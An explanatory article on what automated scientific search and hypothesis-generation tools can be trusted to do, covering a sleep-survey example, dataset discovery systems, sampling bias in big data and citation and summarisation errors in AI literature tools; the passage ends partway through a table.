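# Scientific search engines that extract features from data and infer models: what automated hypothesis generation can and cannot be trusted to do

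## What a scientific search engine is meant to do

A scientific search engine is software that searches papers and datasets and returns proposed relationships or models as well as documents. It takes measurements out of the data, fits equations to them, runs statistical tests and writes up the result, usually as a hypothesis. A hypothesis is a statement that certain variables are related in a certain way under stated conditions, which evidence could count against. For example, "Among American adults, people with depression report more trouble sleeping" is a hypothesis because a survey could show the opposite. "Sleep and mood are connected somehow" hardly qualifies, because it doesn't say what the connection is. Researchers had programs with some of these abilities by the 1970s, and the current ones run on language models. Because all these programs can test thousands of ideas, they will find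 patterns that are not real and describe them as fluently as the real ones.

### A question about sleep

Suppose a user asks such a tool which factors in a national health survey predict poor sleep. Huang and Huang (2023) studied almost exactly this question in *Use of machine learning to identify risk factors for insomnia*, using data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which collects interviews, physical examinations and blood tests from a sample of Americans. They ran the steps themselves with standard machine-learning software, but an automated tool would have to take the same steps, so their study gives a fair idea of what the tool would return.

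The tool first has to find the data the user needs, which are in the 2017–2018 round of the survey. Interviewers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the survey, asked people whether they had ever told a doctor or other health professional that they had trouble sleeping; 1,621 said yes and 4,535 said no. Someone who lies awake every night but has never told a health professional counts as a no. The more recent 2021–2023 round is unsuitable because it left out the questions on sleep disorders and asked only when people usually fall asleep and wake up.

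The tool then reads the papers. If it read only the abstract of Huang and Huang's study, it would extract "a physician diagnosis of insomnia" as the outcome. But the methods section defines the outcome as a yes to the question above, which does not record a diagnosis.

Next the tool needs features, which are measurable quantities computed from raw data and used as inputs to a model. Hours of sleep, not counting naps, is one example. If a person reports falling asleep at 23:20 and waking at 6:00, the difference is 6 hours 40 minutes, which the CDC rounds to 6.5 hours. Huang and Huang started from several hundred candidate features (684 in the abstract, 783 in the methods section).

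A model is an equation, rule or program that predicts one quantity from others. "Everyone over 60 has trouble sleeping" is a model, though an inaccurate one. Huang and Huang used XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 600. Given one person who had answered yes and one who had answered no, it scored the first higher 87% of the time. It flagged 77% of the people who had answered yes and somewhat under a quarter of those who had answered no. Since 29% of the sample had answered yes, fewer than 60 of every 100 people flagged had done so.

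Before fitting the model, Huang and Huang had screened the features one at a time by p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no real effect and the test's assumptions held. Suppose 36 of 100 left-handed people report trouble sleeping, and 26 of 100 right-handed people do. If handedness made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up in about one such survey in eight, so the p-value is about 0.13. People often misread this as the probability that the hypothesis is wrong. Researchers commonly accept anything below 0.05. If none of 684 features were related to sleep, about 34 would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. Huang and Huang required a p-value below 0.0001, which reduces the expected number of flukes to 0.07, and 64 features passed.

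A stricter threshold reduces a test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real effect. For example, if a habit raises the rate of trouble sleeping from 26% to 31%, a test comparing 1,000 people who have the habit with 1,000 who don't would detect the effect about 70% of the time at the 0.05 level, but only about 8% of the time at 0.0001. So the 64 results that passed are probably not flukes, but many real influences may be missing from the list.

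The other safeguard is held-out data, which is kept out of the search and used only to check its results. Huang and Huang set aside a fifth of their 7,929 people for this, but they also used that fifth to pick the best of four types of model, so it played a part in the search. Choosing among only four probably didn't inflate the best model's score much, but a program that tried four thousand could inflate it a lot.

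The last step is the report. The strongest predictor was the score on a depression questionnaire, the Patient Health Questionnaire, which accounted for 31.1% on the study's measure of importance, against 7.5% for age in second place. A tool would write that depression is the leading risk factor for insomnia. But the questionnaire, which CDC describes as a nine-item screening instrument, includes an item on "trouble sleeping or sleeping too much", so the predictor partly measures the outcome. Refitting the model without that item would show how much of the link is left, but Huang and Huang do not report doing this. They take some reassurance from the match between their model's patterns and earlier research, but a link between depression and bad sleep would match earlier research even with the sleep item included. A stricter p-value would not have helped either, because the association is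 in the data and the mistake would be in the report's interpretation of it.

### The proposals, from the 1970s to 2026

The early discovery programs were meant to do much less than this. DENDRAL and its companion METADENDRAL worked with mass spectra, which an instrument records by breaking up a molecule and weighing the fragments. According to Sparkes (2010), METADENDRAL took in possible chemical structures and their spectra, and inferred hypotheses about which parts of a structure explained which parts of a spectrum. *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?* (Kell and Oliver, 2004) credits these projects with showing that a computer could do induction, inferring a general rule from particular cases, by searching through candidate rules. Both programs were limited to one kind of instrument and one kind of rule. In the 1980s Don Swanson broadened the source material to the published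 literature, linking fish oil to a circulation disorder. *Ideometrics* treats that link as the founding case of automated hypothesis generation.

The next promise was that the machine would also run the experiments. In *Towards 2020 Science*, Muggleton and Zauner pointed to a working example, the Robot Scientist. It started with several rival hypotheses about what a yeast gene does, chose the experiment that would best distinguish them, had laboratory robots grow yeast without the gene on different nutrients, and checked within a day whether the yeast had died. Choosing experiments this way cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as picking at random. The yeast problem was favourable because each trial ended in a clear yes or no.

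James Evans and Rzhetsky (2010), in *Philosophy of science. Machine science*, predicted that within a decade better tools would allow "automated, high-volume hypothesis generation" to guide experiments in biomedicine, chemistry, physics and even the social sciences. Kelsey and Wallace (2010), in *Machine Science in Biomedicine*, quoted the forecast and compared it with three of their own studies on human fertility. In those studies, software fitted curves in bulk and did much of the data collection, by downloading recent papers and helping to read points off published charts. But people still had to read each paper, judge whether two laboratories had counted the same thing, and in one case go to a medical library in person to order a copy of a 1951 Swedish thesis. Kelsey and Wallace concluded that this kind of study could not be fully automated.

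By 2014 computer scientists were describing a program closer to a research assistant. It would find and summarise relevant work in any language, look for hypotheses that agreed or clashed with a current project, and rerun old analyses whenever a better method came out. The statistician Jeff Leek had meanwhile suggested a machine that would run one fixed analysis for each kind of data. Neither idea needed language models, which arrived later and changed what people thought they could build.

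In *Position*, Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024), a group partly from the Allen Institute for AI, made the case for the new technology. They divided the work into hypothesis search, which produces candidates from the data and existing knowledge, and hypothesis verification, which tests them on the data supplied. Their demonstration, DataVoyager, is an agent, meaning a language model that can run code, read the results and decide its next step. Copies of GPT-4 acted as planner, programmer, data expert and critic. Asked how body weight relates to saving habits in a long-running US survey, the system worked out which columns recorded saving and computed a correlation of −0.031, which is close to zero. It also reported a statistically significant interaction, meaning that the relationship differed between groups of people, and proposed more variables to include. Majumder and colleagues acknowledged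 that language models invent results and handle unusual tools badly, so they wanted tested software to do the calculations and a human to steer. They also surveyed existing systems and found none that could do all of automated discovery robustly, so on that evidence the 2010 forecast missed its date.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe an agent that works on a dataset for up to twelve hours and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code per run. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has combined the two lines of proposals by adding large language models to a robot scientist called Eve and using it to study yeast. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, call this combination a fifth paradigm of science, but still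 leave the framing of problems, critical judgment and accountability to people. That reservation is consistent with *Automating the practice of science*, which reports that automation has mostly succeeded on tasks with clearly specified objectives, unlike the open-ended task of finding something interesting.

### Why search without a question

The simplest argument for these tools is that they can process more papers than a researcher can read. *Data science for the scientific life cycle* says that researchers' hypotheses are limited by how many papers they can read in a year, how much they can hold in their head, and their biases. Kosmos goes through about 1,500 papers in a run. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a human expert needs fifteen minutes per paper, so reading that many would take 375 hours, or a little over two months of full-time work.

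Kell and Oliver made a different and probably better argument, which does not depend on speed. They wrote that many fields are "data-rich but hypothesis-poor". When biologists sequenced whole genomes, they found that hypothesis-driven work had missed about 40% of the genes, even in organisms they had studied for decades. Oliver had worked on the first yeast chromosome to be sequenced, with no specific hypothesis in mind, and it turned out to carry about five times as many genes as classical genetics had found.

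Critics often call such work "a fishing expedition". They object that data gathered without a question yield only patterns, and that a pattern explains nothing. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* updates this objection by arguing that induction alone compresses regularities already in the data, while science also needs new causal explanations and some idea of what would happen if things were different.

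Kell and Oliver replied that the two ways of working complement each other. Observations suggest a hypothesis, the hypothesis predicts new observations, an experiment checks them, and the cycle repeats. Kepler worked through a table of numbers and found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Newton later explained this with gravity. Erwin Chargaff measured the bases in DNA and noticed that they fell into two pairs, with the two bases in each pair present in roughly equal amounts. He called the regularity "perhaps meaningless", but it became a clue to the double helix.

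The examples of Kepler and Chargaff are a good reply to anyone who says that science must start from a hypothesis. They are weaker support for a program that returns hundreds of patterns, because people remember these two successes and nobody keeps a list of the regularities that led nowhere. Chargaff himself couldn't tell whether his regularity would lead anywhere. Whether searching for patterns without a hypothesis is worthwhile depends on how many of the patterns are real and how much work it takes to check each one.

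### Exploring and confirming

Exploring data means searching it for a claim worth making. Confirming a claim means stating it first, then testing it on evidence that wasn't used to come up with it. People confuse the two because the same calculation can be used for either.

One of Kelsey and Wallace's fertility studies is a clear example of exploration. They pooled 325 measurements of the number of egg-containing follicles in human ovaries, used software to fit 268 curves, and kept the best-fitting curve that was biologically plausible. On that curve, the monthly loss of follicles peaks at age 14 to 15. They listed four possible explanations: the loss helps to bring on puberty, puberty changes the loss, the peak is a fluke, or the model is wrong and the peak falls at another age. They acknowledged that they had no validation for the curve. Measurements from new ovaries could distinguish between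 some of these explanations, but the original 325 could not, because the idea came from them.

For a second study, on a hormone in the blood, the researchers had enough data to hold half back for testing. The best curve accounted for 45% of the variation in the half they fitted and 43% in the other half, so it was not just fitting noise. They then called the model "highly likely to be correct in biomedical terms", which is more than the test supports. More than half the variation remains unexplained, and because both halves came from the same kinds of published studies, the test would not catch an error common to those studies.

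Held-out data also can't establish cause and effect. When students tried AutoDiscovery, a program that chooses its own hypotheses, it suggested that routine diagnostic tests may wear batteries out. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* notes that confirming this would take a controlled experiment.

### What a user might trust the tool for

A user may trust a tool to propose an idea worth testing, to report correctly what the data show, or to establish that a claim is true. A tool can be good at one of these and poor at another.

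Proposing hypotheses requires the least accuracy. A wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to check, so a tool that is usually wrong can still be useful where checking is quick. In the sleep example, "look at depression" would be a good suggestion despite the circular item.

A report is correct if someone else, given the same data, would get the same answer. Mitchener and colleagues tested something close to this by having scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the program's code or citations. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and found support for 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation held up. These percentages are consistent with 11 correct interpretations out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36%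 to 77%. Even so, one would expect interpretations to be less reliable, and they are what most users want from such a tool.

Correctly reporting what a dataset shows doesn't establish that a claim about the world outside it is true. Majumder and colleagues suggest that verification "could be fail-proof" when the data are already in hand, which may be right for claims about the dataset itself. One Kosmos run analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for the 15 leading substances matched the original team's almost exactly. The program then concluded that the cooled brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues do not treat that as settled, because the data give the amount of each substance at a single moment, and telling recycling from new production takes measurements over time.

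## Finding datasets that can answer a question

In the sleep example, the tool had to find the round of the health survey that asked about sleep disorders. The rounds' names differ only in their dates, so a search by title would not have shown which one it was. A program can search for data by each dataset's written description, the contents of its columns and rows, or models fitted to the data.

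### Searching descriptions

Most search services match the user's words against a dataset's metadata, such as its title, date, subject tags and description. This works only if someone has written the metadata. At Berkeley Lab's Molecular Foundry, microscope cameras collect up to a terabyte of data in under ten minutes, and visiting scientists had to sort through the images by hand. A Berkeley team built a search engine called Science Search to generate the metadata automatically. It tagged the images with keywords from instrument timestamps, user logs, publications and the scientists' proposals. The team tried it on the Foundry's microscope images and gave researchers there a beta version, but the announcement of Science Search has no figures on how often the tags were right. Tags from proposals seem especially risky, since a proposal describes what someone planned to photograph, and the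 image may show something else.

*DataFinder* (Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that takes a sentence about a research idea and ranks the descriptions of about 7,000 datasets used in AI research. The program was trained on 17,495 examples that software had extracted from papers. For the test, people with machine-learning expertise turned the abstracts of 392 other papers into queries, and a dataset counted as relevant if the paper had used it. On average, 16% of the first five results were relevant, and those five included 31% of all the relevant datasets. The typical query had only three relevant datasets, so even a perfect list of five would have scored 60% on the first measure. Google Dataset Search, limited to the same collection, scored 9.7% and 19.5% on the two measures with keywords and found almost nothing with full sentences.

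This way of scoring rewards popularity. If the program finds a better dataset that the researchers overlooked, the scoring counts it as an error. In every field that Viswanathan and colleagues examined, more than half of the papers using public data used one of the five most popular datasets. A program trained on those choices will probably keep recommending datasets that researchers have already mined repeatedly, such as NHANES.

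Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery*, ran a much larger test of the same kind, with 21,272 queries and 8,058 NASA datasets. A language model wrote the queries from paper abstracts, and the datasets each paper cited counted as the correct answers. The best trained system combined keyword matching, which is good at exact names of satellites and instruments, with a model trained on the citations. It placed over five times as large a share of the cited datasets in its top ten results as a system that compared meanings without that training. A language model then reordered the results, which raised the ranking score by 16%. The score for each query is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct dataset, so a correct dataset in second place scores 1/2 if the first result is wrong. On a sample of 200 queries, letting the model search the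 web seemed to help a little more.

Yu and colleagues warn that a similar description doesn't make a dataset suitable. A program may rank a dataset highly because its description mentions the right concepts, even though the dataset lacks the variable the user needs.

### Searching columns and rows

One solution is to search the tables themselves. *Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout* (Lin, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for about 6,500 tables from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. DataScout has a language model invent three tables that would satisfy a user's request, each with column names and an example row, and then looks for real tables that resemble them. It also indexes every column by its name and first ten values, so a search for "movie name" can find a column headed "title". Tables are labelled by level of detail, so users can keep only those with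 one row per country, for example. The language model also writes a note on each dataset's uses and limitations. When one user wanted to predict basketball results from LaMelo Ball's shooting, the model noted that the data stopped in 2014, six years before he started playing for Charlotte.

Twelve people each chose a task and tried it with DataScout, Kaggle's keyword search and a stripped-down DataScout that searched only by meaning. Ten found a promising dataset with DataScout, seven with Kaggle and six with the stripped-down version. That is encouraging, but with so few people, the p-value for ten successes against six is at least about 0.125. Their relevance ratings for the results did not differ significantly either.

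The clearest change was in speed. People took 37 seconds to judge a dataset with DataScout and about two minutes with the other tools. This is an improvement only if the notes were right. "Success" meant the participant thought the dataset deserved a closer look, and nobody checked whether it could answer the question.

### Searching with fitted models

A researcher who has data can use it as the query. Faisal, Peltonen and colleagues (2014), in *Toward computational cumulative biology by combining models of biological datasets*, did this with gene expression data, which measures how active each gene is in a tissue sample. Their archive held 206 datasets with 5,372 samples in total.

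They first reduced each sample to activity scores for known groups of genes. Then they fitted a model to each dataset that gives a probability for any sample one might show it. For example, a model fitted to muscle samples gives a high probability to another muscle sample and a low one to blood. When a new dataset arrives, the program looks for the mixture of old models that best accounts for it:

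p(x) = θ₁p₁(x) + θ₂p₂(x) + … + θ₀p₀(x)

Here x is one of the new samples, p₁(x) is the probability that the first old model gives it, and θ₁ is the weight on that model. The last term accounts for novelty with p₀, a broad model of the whole archive that gets the weight when no earlier dataset fits. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The program searches for the weights that maximize the product of p(x) over all the new samples, with a penalty for putting too much weight on a few datasets. The old datasets with the largest weights appear first in the search results.

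Suppose the archive has only a muscle model and a blood model, and the new dataset has ten samples. The muscle model gives each of the first six samples a probability of 0.08, and the blood model gives each 0.01. For the other four, these probabilities are swapped. The novelty model gives every sample 0.02. Ignoring the penalty, the best weights are 0.63 for muscle, 0.37 for blood and zero for novelty. The search finds both old datasets because each explains part of the new one, even though neither resembles it as a whole. If both old models had given all ten samples 0.01, all the weight would have gone to the novelty model.

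Faisal and colleagues counted a result as relevant if it shared at least one of 96 biological categories with the query. By that standard their method beat keyword search, with a mean average precision of 0.44 (a perfect ranking scores 1). At most a small part of this performance came from the program recognizing the habits of particular laboratories, because the score fell only to 0.42 when they excluded all results from the same laboratory as the query.

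They also compared the 200 strongest links with citations, and half of them matched. This count is generous because it included papers that shared a reference or were both cited by a third paper. The other half could be connections that researchers had missed or meaningless resemblances, and citations can't be used to tell them apart. The comparison also revealed that, among eight datasets that explained many others but had few citations, two had wrong publication entries in the database.

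The strongest link between different tissue categories joined a study of myeloma, a blood cancer, to a larger study from the same laboratory that included most of the same samples. The match is correct, but anyone who treated the two studies as independent evidence would count the same patients twice. Another strong link joined muscle diseases to bipolar disorder. Faisal and colleagues note that other researchers have associated both with shortened telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. I'd be cautious about that kind of support, because 206 datasets make about 21,000 pairs, and a biologist can probably find something in common between the two datasets in most pairs afterwards.

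Faisal and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It works within one measurement technology, on carefully prepared data, and it treats each sample as coming from a single earlier source, so a patient with two diseases would fit badly. It also needs a stored model for every dataset, which they called "far from realistic" at the time. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a related system, *ModsNet*, which takes an example dataset from the user and returns existing models that should work well on it. They tested it on 98,257 recorded results of models that find peaks in X-ray measurements, and its rankings scored about 1.3 times as high as those of the alternatives.

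### Agents that catalogue raw data

Language-model agents can now open the files and write the missing metadata. *Making Sense of Data in the Wild* (Graziani, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a collection of catalysis research in Zenodo, a public archive. Many of the original descriptions only repeated the title or abstract of the associated paper. The agents downloaded the files and papers, worked out the distribution of values in each column, captioned the images and wrote descriptions more than twice as long as the originals.

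The agents' longer descriptions hardly improved the search. On 548 test questions, the right dataset came first 38% of the time with the agents' descriptions and 39% with the originals. It was in the top ten 60% of the time with the agents' descriptions and 56% with the originals. The test may have slightly favored the originals, because a language model wrote the questions from the papers and many of the original descriptions were copied from the same papers.

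*Scientific Data Skills* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset a package of instructions that tells an agent what the files contain, how to read them and what to check. People review each package before publication. On 104 queries, an agent ranked the right dataset first 84 times with these packages and 74 times with the ordinary records. The evidence that the packages help an agent understand the data is much weaker. The agent met 23 of 24 criteria with the packages and 22 with the dataset's web page.

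Finding the data and also analyzing them correctly is harder, and until recently few people tested it. According to *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), KramaBench was then the only public data-science benchmark that explicitly required a program to find its data. *SciDataSailor* (2026) adds a test on raw scientific repositories, where an agent has to inspect the files and work out how they are organized. Another new benchmark, CoDA-Bench, gives agents a messy file system with hundreds of datasets. *UrbanDS* (2026) reports that strong agents still struggle on CoDA-Bench to both find the data and run correct code. So it is worth checking which file an agent opened before reading its conclusions.

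### Checks before using a dataset

Several people Lin and colleagues interviewed found serious flaws in a dataset only after downloading it and exploring it for a long time. Asking a few questions would reveal many of these flaws earlier.

Whether a dataset can answer a question depends partly on who is in it and who is left out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the example of American unemployment insurance records, which cover more than 90% of the workforce but no federal employers. They could be excellent for studying restaurant wages but useless for comparing federal and private pay. Meng concludes that data quality always means quality for a particular study.

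The user needs to know how each variable was measured, including the wording of the question or the type of instrument, the units, and any corrections. A column name is rarely enough. For example, "insomnia" turned out to mean a yes to a question about telling a doctor. Huang, Long and colleagues add that two files in the same format may hold different measurements, or the same measurement at different stages of processing.

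Whether a dataset can answer a question depends partly on which values are missing and why. A blank can mean that a person refused to answer, that an instrument failed or that the question didn't apply. Many programs drop every row that contains a blank. If ten columns each lack 5% of their values, and the gaps are unrelated, this removes about 40% of the rows. The people who remain may also differ from those removed.

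It matters whether a dataset is simulated, because the patterns in simulated data are the ones a programmer put in, perhaps without meaning to. One DataScout user looking for records of real money transfers found only synthetic ones in the collection. Simulated reactor data have already misled users of a discovery program.

Two sources can be joined only if they share an identifier and agree on units, dates and definitions. Sales figures for each drug don't match up with sales figures for each brand, even if both columns are called "sales". It helps to count the rows before and after joining, because if 5,000 people become 5,600 rows, some of them matched more than once. For gene expression, *Expression Atlas in 2026* describes a service that re-analyzes datasets from several archives with standard procedures. This removes differences in processing, but it can't undo differences in how laboratories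 collected the samples. The two sources may also contain the same people, as the myeloma studies show.

### Why size does not cure a biased sample

It is tempting to think that a dataset with millions of records must be safe even if some people are missing. Meng worked out when this is true. Suppose a dataset covers a fraction f of a population, and someone uses its average to estimate the average for everyone. The error is

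error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the quantity varies across the population, and ρ is the correlation between the quantity and being recorded. To calculate ρ, give everyone in the population a 1 if they are in the dataset and a 0 if they aren't, and correlate those numbers with the quantity.

The average among recorded people differs from the average for everyone by the covariance between the quantity and the ones and zeros, divided by f. The ones and zeros have a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the formula. It is exact for any dataset whose recorded values are correct. If people lie, their answers add a further error.

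Meng applied this to the 2016 American presidential election. Data from a large survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, meaning that his voters were slightly less likely to be recorded. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, state their preference and half of all voters support him, then σ is 0.5 and the error is −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5, or about −0.025. His support in the dataset would be about 47.5% instead of 50%.

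A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.025 when n is about 400, so the 2.3 million records are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In a town of 100,000 voters, a 1% sample with the same ρ would have only 1,000 records but be about as accurate. The extra records add almost no accuracy, but they shrink the margin of error given by the usual formula to ±0.06 percentage points, when the real error is 2.5 points.

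A correlation of 0.005 can produce an error of 2.5 points because so few people answer. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) explains the correlation as Trump voters being 0.1 percentage points less likely to answer. Only 1% of people answer at all, so about 0.95% of his supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. This makes his supporters almost a tenth less likely to be in the data.

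Covering more of the population helps, but slowly. With the same ρ, a sample of 10% of the voters would be about as accurate as a random sample of 4,400. If ρ were 0.05, a sample of half the electorate, about 115 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has a 1 for inclusion. Meng could estimate it because the election revealed the true result. A sample can match the population on age, sex and other demographics and still give the wrong answer, as in Marginal Revolution's version of the example. If a small random sample of the same population exists, Meng recommends giving it far more weight than its size would suggest.

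## Summarising published research

In the sleep example, the tool would have got the outcome wrong if it had read only the abstract. Many current tools only read papers. A user types a question such as "Does melatonin help older people fall asleep?" and gets a few pages of text with citations.

### How a tool answers a question

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant text and a language model then writes an answer from it. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. It searches 45 million open-access papers, split into blocks of 250 words. Each block is turned into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the question in the same way and takes the 100 blocks with the closest numbers. It adds papers from a keyword search and a web search, using only the abstract if the full text isn't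 free. A paper that none of these searches finds can't appear in the answer, and an abstract may leave out important details.

A second model then processes the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The ranking also depends on how often other papers have cited the source, and each paper can contribute at most three passages. A heavily cited study can therefore displace a new one, and the selection may omit the paragraph that describes a study's main weakness.

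Next, the language model writes a draft from the top passages, with a citation marker for each. It lists up to three improvements, searches again if something is missing, and revises the draft. While writing, it can drop a qualification, merge two studies or add a claim that isn't in any passage.

Finally, the model checks the citations. If a claim lacks a citation it needs, the model looks for a passage to attach. This is risky because the claim came first, and the passage may be on the same topic without supporting the claim.

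Ai2's research assistant, Asta, works in a similar way. It narrows up to 256 text snippets and 20 abstracts to 50 passages, extracts quotations and groups them by theme. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked it ten questions about research metrics, then asked the same questions four days later. Depending on the question, between 34% and 95% of the references in the first report reappeared in the second. Both reports might be accurate, but someone who asks once sees only one of several possible reading lists.

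### Invented references

Without a search step, language models often make up papers. Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations when they asked it for recent literature. Such references are hard to spot by eye. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that audits of conference papers found invented references that several expert reviewers had missed.

Searching reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents with web search. They tried the web addresses in the answers and looked up the broken ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were broken and had no archived copy. These were probably invented, though a few may have led to real pages that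 the archive missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%. OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5%, so a long search doesn't necessarily produce many invented addresses.

A second test, with different questions, included two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 8% and 9% of their links were broken, which is no clear improvement on the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 17% in medicine and 4% in mathematics. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a program that checks links, confirmed broken links fell below 1%, so invented addresses are probably the easiest citation error to fix.

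### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link shows only that a page exists. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of whether cited sources support a report's claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claim they are attached to. For example, a report might make ten claims and cite one source for each of eight of them. If six of those sources fully support their claims and the other two are irrelevant, recall is 6/10 and precision is 6/8.

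*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on general web research. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. The share of supported claims did not consistently rise in newer models. It fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6.

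When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may be too pessimistic. A language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The scoring also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. If longer searches led to longer passages, this rule could account for part of the decline.

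Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step that introduces errors in three open-source research systems, each made up of several language-model agents that pass notes to one another. They compared sentences from each agent with the material it had received, and counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences. In a system called AI-Q, the agent that summarised all of a search's results at once made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

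The size of the model doesn't explain this. In MS-Agent, another of the systems, the smallest model summarised single documents and made mistakes in 1% of sentences, while a larger one wrote chapters from other agents' notes and made mistakes in 62%. The automatic judge's verdicts matched people's on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, but that error is too small to explain the gap.

In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the agent that compiled them. About a third of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues told the agent not to use uncited notes and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. Citation recall rose by five percentage points, so most of the problem remained.

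People who judge a summary by reading it may not notice its faults. Asai and colleagues asked 16 scientists to compare OpenScholar's answers with answers written by experts. The scientists preferred a small version of OpenScholar to the experts 51% of the time, and a version using GPT-4o 70% of the time. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the experts' answers averaged 424 words, while the two versions' answers averaged 706 and 1,447. The scientists were probably rewarding coverage more than accuracy, although Asai and colleagues found OpenScholar's citations about as accurate as the experts'. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that Asai and colleagues think such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

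Benchmark scores need similar caution. In *AstaBench* (2025), the commercial tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 85.5 and 84.6 out of 100 on computer science questions, OpenAI's research agent 79.4 and Perplexity's 67.3. The score averages coverage, relevance and the two citation measures. When Hwang and colleagues asked experts to rank reports on the same benchmark, the experts agreed on only 55% of comparisons, so a one-point gap between two tools means very little.

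### Missed papers

A summary can cite every source correctly and still leave out most of the evidence. The best test is to compare a tool's summary with a systematic review, in which researchers follow a written plan to search several databases and record why they kept or rejected each study.

In early 2025, Lau and Golder compared the paid version of Elicit with the original searches for four reviews (*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, 2025). On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Of the papers Elicit selected, 42% were relevant, compared with 8% of the records that the original reviewers had to screen. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had missed.

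Elicit did not retrieve 91 of the studies in the original reviews, although 76 of these were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches. Those 76 must have ranked too low, because Elicit keeps only the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant. It retrieved another 34 studies but then rejected them, including one that scored 4.8 when the cutoff required a score above 4.8.

*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* reports a similar result for four reviews on glaucoma, an eye disease. Elicit found 15 of 30 studies for one review but 2 of 32 for another. Elicit may have improved since these tests, but a user can't tell from a fluent summary what share of the studies it covers.

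### Conclusions broader than the study

A model's summary may go further than the researchers' conclusions, even when the model has the right paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a number or limit, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

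In one study, young people with type 2 diabetes who took a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide had better blood sugar control after 26 weeks than those on placebo. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo, and added a claim about safety.

The table gives the number of summaries with a broad conclusion when the models only had to summarise 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the original abstracts had a broad conclusion.

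| Developer | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34, GPT-4 Turbo 50, ChatGPT-4o 65, ChatGPT-4.5 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2 51, LLaMA 3.3 89 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 46 |

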